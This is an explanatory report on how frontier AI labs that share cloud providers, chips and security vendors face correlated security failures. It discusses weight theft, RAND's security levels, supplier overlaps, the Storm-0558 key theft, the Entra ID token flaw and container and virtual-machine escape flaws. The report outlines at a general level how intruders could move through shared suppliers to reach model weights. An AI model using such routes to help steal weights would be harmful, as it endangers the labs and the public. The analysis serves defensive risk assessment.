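# Correlated security failures when frontier AI labs share infrastructure or security vendors

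## Model weights, shared suppliers and correlated failure

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them rent computers from the same cloud companies, and they rely on some of the same software, data suppliers and outside testers. A shared supplier is a company or software project that two or more labs depend on, directly or through another supplier. An intruder who gets into a shared supplier may find a way into more than one lab, and if the supplier breaks down, more than one lab may have to stop work.

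How much a correlated failure matters depends on what it affects. An afternoon's server outage costs a lab some money and annoys its customers, but if an attacker steals a copy of its best model, the lab cannot get it back.

### What a lab has to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. They are expensive to produce but cheap to use. In a study of how labs can secure their weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit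 into, though RAND noted that the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

Labs also hold training code, research methods and data, and some of these are harder to guard than the weights. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, and most people who work with a model never need to read the raw numbers. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many more employees have to know it. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that algorithmic secrets can likewise amount to a couple of lines of code and still speed up a rival's research. Training data are less secret, since labs often scrape them from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators.

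Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let people and programs into a lab's systems. They have little value in themselves, and a lab that notices they have been stolen can cancel them. Until it does, the thief may be able to use them to reach everything else the lab protects. A lab also has to preserve the integrity of its models, meaning that they behave as the lab trained them to, and their availability, meaning that customers can use them when they need to.

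Unlike stolen credentials, copied model weights cannot be revoked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, explains that hosting sites can remove the weights of openly released models, which deters casual users, but that anyone who has already downloaded them can keep, alter and repost them. A stolen copy is at least as hard to retrieve, because the developer may not know who has it. The developer can fix a flaw for every customer who uses the model on its servers, but it cannot fix the stolen copy. The thief can also retrain that copy to remove its safeguards, free of the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate company.

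According to the same report, the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best models that anyone could download, so the advantage a thief gains from stealing one might last only about that long. The stolen model would still have any dangerous abilities it had when it was taken.

### Theft, tampering and outage

A supplier failure can lead to theft, tampering or an outage, and sharing a supplier does not affect all three in the same way.

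Outages are the most direct kind of shared failure. If two labs run their models at the same cloud company and its machines go down, both labs' models stop running without any further action by an attacker. However, the harm mostly ends when service returns, and both labs still have their weights.

With tampering, an intruder changes the training data, the code or the model itself. One altered software package can reach every lab that installs it. A lab that discovers the change can go back to a clean copy if it has kept one, but discovery is the difficulty. Thiergart warned that covert sabotage can be very hard to detect and may act gradually, so that a lab uses up resources on a model that underperforms. She also argued that the incentive for sabotage rises steeply once rival countries are neck and neck. (Theft presumably pays least at that point, since each side already has a comparable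 model.)

Of the failures that a breach at a shared supplier can cause, weight theft follows least automatically. An intruder inside a cloud company still has to find each lab's weights, get past any encryption and access rules protecting them, and move terabytes of data out undetected. The intruder may therefore be able to reach two labs but steal weights from only one. Once weights are stolen, though, fixing the supplier's systems does not undo the loss.

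Stolen access at one company can also lead to altered software at another. In October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. One of its customers was Cursor, which makes a coding tool. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from Cursor's coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, which led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's marketplace.

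### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class:

- At SL1, a system can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- At SL2, it can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals, who put in moderate effort or have no particular target.
- At SL3, it can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
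- At SL4, it can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- At SL5, one could plausibly claim that it stops most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The higher levels also demand more of a lab's suppliers. At SL2, a lab reviews its vendors' security. At SL3, the security of its supply chain has to match its own, and at SL5 it uses only software and hardware that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. A lab is therefore not at SL3 if its own offices and accounts meet that level but a vendor with access to its weights could stop only opportunists. RAND was explicit that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Supply chain attacks are one of its nine categories and include attacks through services the lab uses, outside code in its software, and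 vendors that hold its information.

RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not integrity or availability. A high level therefore does not imply protection against sabotage or outages. The SL5 measures put security firmly ahead of availability, so a lab that adopted them might have to accept longer interruptions.

In its main chapters, RAND did not rate any lab's security level as of 2024. Many of the experts it interviewed believed that many organisations already had a lot of the measures in place, especially at the lower levels, but RAND judged SL5 to be "currently not possible". Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She said that this was her own estimate and that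 the labs do not publish such information. Her estimate is informed and deserves some weight, but nobody outside the labs can check it.

Assessments from 2026 are consistent with this but not conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes security that varies across the industry. Some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field most needed. Confidential computing ranked fourth. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use, so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it, and RAND had made it a requirement of SL4 two years earlier. A tamper-proof hardware module for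 weights ranked eighth, and RAND had wanted something similar developed for SL5. The inclusion of both in a list of needs suggests that the upper levels remained largely unbuilt. The ranking calls for some caution because several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to frontier labs, and they disclosed that the firm could profit from their recommendations.

### Correlated and common-cause failure

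Correlated failure means that failures at several labs occur together more often than independent failures would. The plainest example is a common-cause failure, in which a single event, such as the theft of a supplier's key, causes failures at several labs. Failures can also be correlated without a single event causing them. A criminal group may perfect a technique at one lab and repeat it at the next, or two labs may make the same mistake because they followed the same advice.

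Suppose two labs each have a hypothetical 10% chance of being compromised in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are compromised in the same year is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If every failure instead comes from an event that compromises both labs, that chance is 10%.

Real cases will lie in between, depending on the common-cause share, which is the fraction of a lab's failure probability that comes from events that also hit the other lab. If the share is one half, a shared event happens in 5% of years. For each lab's total to remain 10%, its independent chance of failure in the other 95% of years must be about 5.3%. The probability that both labs fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other shares.

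| Common-cause share | Both labs fall | Exactly one falls | Neither falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| One tenth | 1.8% | 16.4% | 81.8% |
| One half | 5.3% | 9.5% | 85.3% |
| All | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Even if only a tenth of each lab's risk comes from shared events, the chance that both labs are compromised nearly doubles. Years without any compromise also become more common. The average number of compromised labs is 0.2 a year in every row, because each lab's risk stays at 10%. The expected loss therefore rises only if two compromises together do more than twice the harm of one. In practice, changing supplier may also raise or lower the 10% itself.

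The Fireworks breaches show how a common cause can affect several ordinary companies. David reports that Uber, Cursor and Notion, which makes workplace software, each traced an incident to Fireworks. Some of the trouble began at one of Fireworks's own suppliers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines on October 23, and the next day used it to reach the company's development machines, causing further harm to customers' data. Even a customer that had checked Fireworks thoroughly might not have known about that provider.

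### Weight theft in the public record

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND wrote in 2024 that there had been at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, referring to press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The two statements are consistent only if a leak does not count as a confirmed theft. Leaks and thefts have much the same result for the developer, because outsiders obtain the weights in both cases.

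Intruders got into Microsoft's email systems, and according to Thiergart, an engineer left Google with over 500 documents about chip design. As far as is publicly known, neither of these lesser losses involved model weights.

The lack of confirmed cases is more reassuring about criminals than about states, because criminals who want a ransom or a sale tend to make themselves known and states do not. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. The public record is therefore weak evidence about the attackers SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

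No confirmed theft of weights from a frontier lab appears to have become public between then and mid-November 2026. Distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers, did make news. Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026) relays OpenAI's description of a campaign that extracted hidden reasoning from its models through ordinary accounts, without a break-in. RAND includes distillation in its list of attack methods, but distillation produces an imitation of the model, and the weights never leave the lab.

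The closest thing to a weight theft in 2026 is again the Fireworks case, and accounts of it differ. The Russian business outlet Инк includes model weights in the compromised data that Fireworks acknowledged on November 9. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the intruders reached partly built models in some cases, and places this in the earlier of the October breaches. Greig, writing about the same company notice as Инк, mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" but no weights. Fireworks gives developers access to open models, so the files may have been weights that anyone could already download, or versions that customers had adapted, which would be a real loss to those customers. None of the three accounts lists a frontier lab's closed model among the stolen data.

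## Which suppliers the labs share

Cloud partners own virtually all the computers that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI (bought by SpaceX and now called SpaceXAI) are each part of a company that owns large data centres, but these companies also rent capacity to and from others. By late 2026, rental contracts linked each of the five labs, or its parent company, to at least one of the others.

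### Rented computers

Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's principal suppliers in 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's published list of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle its customers' data, also included Google, Amazon and the chipmaker Cerebras under cloud infrastructure. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until early 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI (2025) announced in November that it would immediately start using Amazon's data centres for work ranging from running ChatGPT to training new models. Amazon said that under a later agreement OpenAI would also use two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic already depended on Amazon and its Trainium chips. In April 2026, Anthropic called Amazon its primary provider for training and critical work, and said that it was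 using over a million Trainium2 chips.

Anthropic's other main supplier in 2025 was Google, and Epoch AI adds CoreWeave and SpaceX for 2026. Anthropic disclosed the size of many of its contracts in its October 2026 IPO prospectus. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* uses the prospectus to report large commitments to the three biggest cloud companies, SpaceX, and two specialist AI clouds, Fluidstack and Lambda. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, also describes a deal with Nscale, another specialist AI cloud.

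Published totals for these commitments differ. The Indian Express gives $895.4 billion through 2045 for computing power and chips, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion. The two totals presumably count different things, and the figures for single contracts are more reliable.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent data-centre capacity from SpaceX, which owns a competing lab. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, near Memphis, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, according to a passage of the prospectus in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also both supply Anthropic and compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors these companies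 could put their own computing needs first, and could learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete.

Meta held roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and still rents more. CoreWeave disclosed the terms of one rental contract, Quartz reports, and Nebius, a Dutch specialist AI cloud, announced another, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026). IT Pro's *Google strikes big win with $10 billion Meta cloud deal* relies on unnamed sources for its account of a Google contract, and Epoch AI notes that nobody has officially confirmed a reported deal with Oracle. Meta may also become a supplier, as it was considering selling spare computing power to outside customers, according to Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026).

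| Customer | Supplier | Reported size and term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38bn over seven years, before the Trainium deal | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | $22bn, signed in 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Google | $121.3bn | The Indian Express |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110bn, to April 2036 | Hindustan Times |
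| Anthropic | Fluidstack | $50bn | The Indian Express |
| Anthropic | Nscale | $45bn over six years | Kobie |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $44.9bn | The Indian Express |
| Anthropic | Lambda | $41.3bn | The Indian Express |
| Meta | CoreWeave | $14.2bn to 2031, plus $21bn to 2032 | Epoch AI; Quartz |
| Meta | Nebius | Up to $27bn over five years | Bloomberg |
| Meta | Oracle | $20bn, unconfirmed | Epoch AI |
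| Meta | Google | $10bn over six years | IT Pro |
| Google | SpaceX | $920m a month from October 2026 | Epoch AI |

These sums roughly indicate how badly an outage at a supplier would hurt a lab. They are a poor guide to the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, and a lab may have to place a copy with a small supplier as well as a large one.

Anthropic has started to reduce its dependence on rivals by leasing whole data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners will find the land and power and manage the sites day to day. Anthropic will therefore still depend on suppliers, but fewer of them will be its competitors.

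### Chips, hosted models and outside services

All five labs or their parent companies use Nvidia's chips. AMD's chips make up about a fifth of the computing power Meta owns. OpenAI signed a deal for AMD chips in late 2025, and Anthropic plans to buy up to two gigawatts of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Anthropic also rents Google's TPU chips. A chipmaker does not normally operate a lab's machines or hold its weights, so labs that use the same chip mainly share any flaws in its design or built-in software.

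A company that hosts a lab's models is in a more sensitive position because its machines must have the models' weights loaded to answer requests. Many businesses use AI models through their existing cloud accounts. In its April announcement, Anthropic said that Claude was the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds: Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* confirms that Claude is available on Microsoft's cloud and adds that Anthropic operates the model there. Microsoft still provides the machines, and customers can sign in with Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID.

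Microsoft advertised its Azure cloud as the only one to offer frontier models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI has since agreed to supply models for a service on Amazon's Bedrock platform, which already offers Anthropic's Claude.

Anthropic makes more of its sales through the large clouds than outsiders had thought. Epoch AI estimated in September that these sales brought in 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models in 2025 and used roughly a tenth of the company's computing power. Anthropic's prospectus, published a month later, puts the share of 2025 sales made through Amazon and Google at 47%, according to IT Pro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. If the two figures measure the same thing, Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power is probably too low as well.

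The two labs also share several smaller suppliers. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors*, a copy of Anthropic's list from June 2026, includes Cloudflare, which carries web traffic; WorkOS, which lets business customers sign in with their company accounts; and Intercom, which provides customer support software. All three are also on OpenAI's list.

Less is public about the companies that supply training data. A lab has no reason to include them in its list of sub-processors, since they do not handle its customers' data. Epoch AI mentions that Meta spent $15 billion in 2025 on a deal to hire the chief executive of one of them, Scale AI. Outside testers can also have extensive access to a lab. Anthropic says that it is giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like that of its own employees, and that it is in early talks with other organisations, including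 Hugging Face. If one testing organisation had such access at several labs, an intruder who took over its staff's accounts might be able to get into all of those labs.

The next table shows each lab's links to the main shared suppliers. "Capacity" means rented computers, and "hosting" means offering the lab's models to the supplier's own customers. Some entries are agreements that have not yet taken full effect. A dash does not rule out a link, especially in the last two rows.

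| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Capacity, chips, hosting | Capacity, chips, hosting | — | — | — |
| Microsoft | Capacity, hosting | Capacity, hosting | — | — | — |
| Google | Capacity | Capacity, chips, hosting | Parent company | Capacity | — |
| Oracle | Capacity | — | — | Capacity (unconfirmed) | Capacity |
| CoreWeave | Capacity | Capacity | — | Capacity | — |
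| SpaceX | — | Capacity | Capacity (for Google) | — | Parent company |
| Nvidia | Chips | Chips | Chips | Chips | Chips |
| AMD | Chips | Chips | — | Chips | — |
| Cloudflare | Web traffic | Web traffic | — | — | — |
| WorkOS | Customer sign-in | Customer sign-in | — | — | — |
| Scale AI | — | — | — | Hired its chief executive | — |
| METR | — | Employee-like access | — | — | — |

OpenAI and Anthropic share the most suppliers. Both rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave, and at least two of those companies host models from both labs. xAI appears to share the fewest suppliers with the other labs, but its parent company is now one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. xAI's entry for Oracle is less certain than the others. xAI trained a model on 20,000 Nvidia chips at Oracle in 2024, and Epoch AI thinks there is a good chance it kept the cluster.

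### Degrees of sharing

Two labs that use the same cloud company may share much of its infrastructure or very little. At a minimum, they share the company itself, including its finances, staff and legal obligations. They may also share its control plane, the systems that create and configure customers' machines and grant access to them. Labs that use the same region, a group of the company's data centres, may rely on the same power supply and network links, and their machines may be in the same building. The closest form of sharing is a single machine that runs both labs' programs, with only software or hardware barriers between them.

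Keeping machines in separate regions helps against a fire or a power cut, but much less against an intruder in the control plane, who may be able to reach several regions at once.

A supplier can largely separate one lab from the others, as Amazon has with Project Rainier, a group of data centres it built to supply Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the main campus, in Indiana, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic is the only or predominant user. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, probably serves only Anthropic, though the evidence for that is weaker. Trainium2 chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025.

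A fire at Amazon's Indiana campus would do great damage to Anthropic and probably little to OpenAI. But Amazon supplies both labs, so a failure in its central systems might affect both, depending on how Amazon manages the campus.

Other arrangements separate customers less completely, or leave the degree of separation unclear. OpenAI began using Amazon's cloud in existing data centres. Parameter reports that an Amazon vice president confirmed that the capacity is separate, though separate machines can still share a building. Meta's contract with Nebius includes $12 billion for dedicated capacity from early 2027 and up to $15 billion for capacity that Nebius is building for other customers. In Memphis, Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 but only part of Colossus 2, so it may share a campus with xAI.

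### Suppliers behind suppliers

Labs can also share a supplier indirectly. Microsoft rents computers from CoreWeave, and Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's filings that Microsoft provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Work that a lab sends to Microsoft could in principle run on CoreWeave's machines, though the filings do not show whether any does. A lab that moved from CoreWeave to Microsoft to spread its risk would need to ask Microsoft whether its work still runs on CoreWeave's machines.

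Anthropic rents computing capacity from both Google and SpaceX, and Google has its own contract to use SpaceX machines. If Google used those machines for its cloud customers, some of the capacity Anthropic rents from Google would be in SpaceX's data centres. Epoch AI does not specify what Google will use the machines for.

Cloudflare listed Google, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave among its sub-processors in October 2025, each for particular products. CoreWeave, for example, supports a Cloudflare service for running AI models, while OpenAI lists Cloudflare for content delivery and web hosting. The list is therefore good evidence that the companies are connected, but it does not show that an outage at Google or CoreWeave would interrupt OpenAI's traffic. Software can create the same kind of link, as when a data supplier such as Mercor builds on an open-source package such as LiteLLM.

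### What the labs do not disclose

Labs rarely disclose which companies manage their employees' logins, protect their laptops and servers, or store their passwords. This is a serious gap in what is known about shared suppliers, because an intruder can use these vendors' products to get into a lab's internal systems.

The sub-processor lists do little to fill the gap, since they cover only companies that handle customers' data. OpenAI lists Okta, a large identity company, because Okta's Auth0 service checks the logins of OpenAI's users. The listing doesn't show whether OpenAI's employees also log in through Okta. Labs have a good reason not to publish their security vendors, since attackers could use the list to decide where to start. But this secrecy also means that several labs could depend on the same vendor without knowing it.

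The lists are also vague about location. OpenAI names the countries where each cloud company processes data, and for Amazon it lists only the United States. Anthropic lists the location for Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "Worldwide". The lists therefore show that both labs use Amazon, but not whether they share a region or a building.

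## How one cloud failure can reach several labs

If two labs use the same cloud company, an attacker could reach both through it in four main ways. The attacker could abuse the systems that control access to customers' accounts, break the barriers between customers (called tenants), exploit a flaw in the software that comes with the chips, or get help from the company's staff.

The kind of evidence differs among these risks. Spies have already used a stolen key to get past Microsoft's identity checks. Most public information about broken barriers and faulty chip software comes from researchers, who reported the flaws before any known attack. The case for a risk from cloud staff rests mostly on argument.

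### Identity systems and the control plane

A cloud company's identity system checks who someone is and issues a token, a digital pass that the company's other services accept as proof of identity. The control plane relies on the token when it creates machines or grants access to them. The company signs its tokens with a secret key, so anyone who copies the key can make tokens that look genuine.

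In May and June 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which several investigators tie to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to forge authentication tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government. It found that Microsoft had issued the key in 2016, for consumer accounts only, and had meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped because the process had led to a major outage. It had no alarm for keys that stayed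 in use too long. A second flaw made Microsoft's business email accept tokens signed with the consumer key. With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

Storm-0558 could therefore have read almost any customer's email, but it picked 22 organisations and about 500 related personal accounts. Microsoft judged that it was collecting intelligence for the Chinese state. A stolen key of this sort makes many customers vulnerable at once, and the attacker then chooses which of them to spy on according to its interests. A spy agency that wanted to know about frontier AI would have good reason to pick several labs.

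The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, through an alert it had built on a log that Microsoft included only in a more expensive licence. Only Microsoft could then identify most of the other victims. A lab in those victims' position might have to wait for its supplier to tell it about a breach.

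Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key but could not confirm any of them by the time the Board finished. It had publicly named a probable cause in September 2023, and admitted to the Board in November that the statement was inaccurate, but did not correct it until the following March. Whether the group also took other keys remained unresolved. That is perhaps the most worrying finding for other customers, because a company can cancel only the keys it knows are stolen. When Microsoft cancelled this one, it saw the group fall back on phishing almost immediately, which suggests that the cancellation worked.

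Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network before. In 2020 Microsoft bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, and gave an Affirmed engineer access to the network from a device that, Microsoft believes, the group already controlled. In 2021 the group used that access to look for documents on how Microsoft manages identity and its Azure cloud. Microsoft suspects that this earlier intrusion is connected to the stolen key but has produced no specific evidence.

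Attackers deliberately target shared identity systems. The Board cites industry findings that link Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, whose login devices tens of millions of people used. DFRLab's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023) reports that attackers in the separate Sunburst hack exposed several US government agencies partly through Azure's identity services.

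A flaw discovered in 2025 could have done more damage than the stolen key. The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, in *One Token to rule them all*, describes a fault in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft's own services used a special type of token to talk to each other, and an old interface failed to check which customer such a token came from. With a token from his own test account, Mollema could have acted as the chief administrator of any other customer, except probably those on the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments. The flaw's official number is CVE-2025-55241. (CVE numbers identify publicly listed security flaws.)

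No setting available to customers would have blocked the attack. An administrator in Entra ID can grant themselves rights over everything the customer keeps in Azure, so the flaw potentially exposed machines and stored files as well as email. Companies often give outside consultants guest accounts, and Mollema found that an attacker could have used these accounts to move from one company to the next. He estimated that an attacker would have needed only minutes to gather the information required to compromise most of Microsoft's business customers.

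SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* reports that neither Mollema nor Microsoft found evidence that anyone had misused the flaw. This is only moderately reassuring, because reading a customer's directory would have left no trace in that customer's logs, so the finding depends on whatever Microsoft records internally. Changes to an account would usually have been logged, but as if a genuine administrator had made them.

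OpenAI was the lab most clearly exposed in July 2025 because it already depended heavily on Azure, whereas Anthropic's partnership with Microsoft came later. A similar flaw today would expose both OpenAI and Anthropic, as would an equivalent failure at Amazon. A failure at Google could affect Meta as well, if Meta's reported contract with Google has taken effect.

An intruder with administrator rights would still have to find a copy of the weights, decrypt it and move it out unnoticed, and the lab may keep the decryption keys somewhere else. Emails, passwords and source code are much smaller, so a lab would probably lose those first.

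Dedicated machines do little to block this route, because the lab may still log in through the same identity system as every other customer. Mollema thought the government clouds were probably not exposed because they sign tokens with their own keys. To get similar protection, a lab would need its provider to sign its tokens with a separate set of keys.

### Barriers between tenants

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one physical machine and keep them apart mainly with virtual machines or containers. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system. A container is a lighter package that holds a program and the files it needs but shares the host machine's operating system with other containers. If either barrier fails, one customer may be able to take over the host and read what the others are running.

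In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets containers use Nvidia's chips. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious container could use the flaw to take full control of its host machine. The danger was greatest at services that let customers run their own containers on shared machines, because an attacker could steal or alter the models of every other customer on the same hardware. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Wiz had earlier used similar weaknesses to reach customers' data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

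The severity of the Nvidia flaw depended on what separated customers besides containers. Upwind argues in *Understanding the NVIDIAScape CVE‑2025‑23266 Container Toolkit Vulnerability* that most AI workloads were probably safe, because where a cloud company gives each customer a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes the container is still confined to that machine. Wiz, which like Upwind sells security software, agrees on this point and advises against relying on containers alone. Google Cloud also tells its customers that containers do not provide a robust security boundary.

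Virtual machines are stronger but can also fail. In July 2026 researchers disclosed Januscape, a 16-year-old flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* warns that an attacker could use it to take over or crash every virtual machine on the same host. The attacker needs full control of one virtual machine, which cloud customers normally have, and the host must allow virtual machines to run inside others.

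Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Januscape, demonstrated it in a Google contest for finding such flaws, SecurityWeek reports. Security Affairs' *Januscape* quotes him naming Google's and Amazon's clouds as examples of the platforms at risk. A contest entry does not show that anyone could have broken into either company's working systems, which may have had other protections. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks, though code demonstrating the flaw was already public. Kim withheld the complete version. GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM Flaw Could Let Privileged L1 Guest Code Escape* describes another flaw in the same part of KVM, also with a public demonstration.

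To use any of these flaws against a lab, an attacker first has to run a program on the same physical machine as the lab. That is unlikely during training, when a lab typically fills whole machines or data centres with its own work. It is more plausible when a cloud company offers the lab's model to customers and also runs those customers' programs on the same machines as the model. Cloud companies publish little about whether they do this.

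An attacker who got onto the right machine might find only part of a large model there, because labs often split such models across several machines. Reaching a second lab would take another break-in, unless both labs happened to share the first machine. Flaws of this kind are therefore more likely to let an attacker repeat a technique at several labs than to compromise them all at once. Similarly, a crash affects only the tenants on one machine.

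Dedicated machines block this route better than the other three, because no other customer runs code on the lab's machine. The protection is incomplete, however. Wiz notes that an attacker could deliver a malicious container without renting space on the same machine, by tampering with a store of container images or tricking a developer. Google Cloud warned in 2026 of flaws in containerd, a program that runs containers, that could let someone with permission to start new containers take over the host. An intruder who had stolen that permission from a lab employee could do this even on a machine that only the lab used.

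### Shared firmware and chip software

A lab that had divided its work between Amazon, Google and Microsoft could still have had the faulty Nvidia toolkit at all three. Wiz calls the toolkit the backbone of many AI services at all the major cloud companies. In July 2025, AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) rated the flaw critical for Amazon's version of Linux. Huawei Cloud's *Notice of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit Container Escape Vulnerabilities* (2025) gave it the same rating in China.

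AWS (2024) had asked some customers to install an update for an earlier flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, which Wiz says also allowed an attacker to take over the host.

How quickly a shared flaw disappears depends partly on who has to repair it. The table compares the main cases.

| Failure | When reported | When repaired | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key | June 16, 2023, by a customer | Late June 2023 | 22 organisations |
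| Entra ID token flaw | July 14, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | None detected by Microsoft |
| Nvidia container flaw | May 17, 2025 | Nvidia's bulletin, July 15, 2025 | None as of July 18, 2025 |
| Januscape | Public on July 7, 2026 | Varies by Linux supplier | None known in July 2026 |

A flaw can last longer in software that many companies run themselves than in a service run by one company. Microsoft ran Entra ID itself, so it could repair the flaw for every customer within three days of the report. Nvidia took two months to publish its bulletin, and then every company that ran the toolkit had to update its own machines. Some may have been slow to do so. ClawBeat's *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026), a summary of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that outdated software with known flaws was common at specialist AI clouds.

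The entry in the Nvidia row comes from MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the flaw's official record, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none". CISA did so only three days after the bulletin, so the entry is weak evidence of what attackers did later.

Firmware, the software built into chips, network cards and the controllers that manage servers, sits beneath the toolkit. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, treats attacks at this level as neglected. Attackers could tamper with equipment, including cables and power or cooling systems, before it is installed. They could also work out secrets such as encryption keys by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. IAPS thinks that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such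 measurement, and that outside researchers struggle to check because the designs are secret. Gaps also persist because several vendors share responsibility for these defences. No attack of this kind on a frontier lab appears to have been publicly reported.

Chip software and firmware have the widest reach of the four routes. One flaw in Nvidia's software could expose all five labs, and a flaw in Amazon's Trainium chips could expose Anthropic and OpenAI. But the attacker would still need a way to reach each lab's machines. With the Nvidia toolkit, that meant getting a malicious container to run on them. The attacker would then have to copy the weights out unnoticed. Dedicated machines prevent attacks from a neighbouring account, but they use the same chips and firmware as shared ones.

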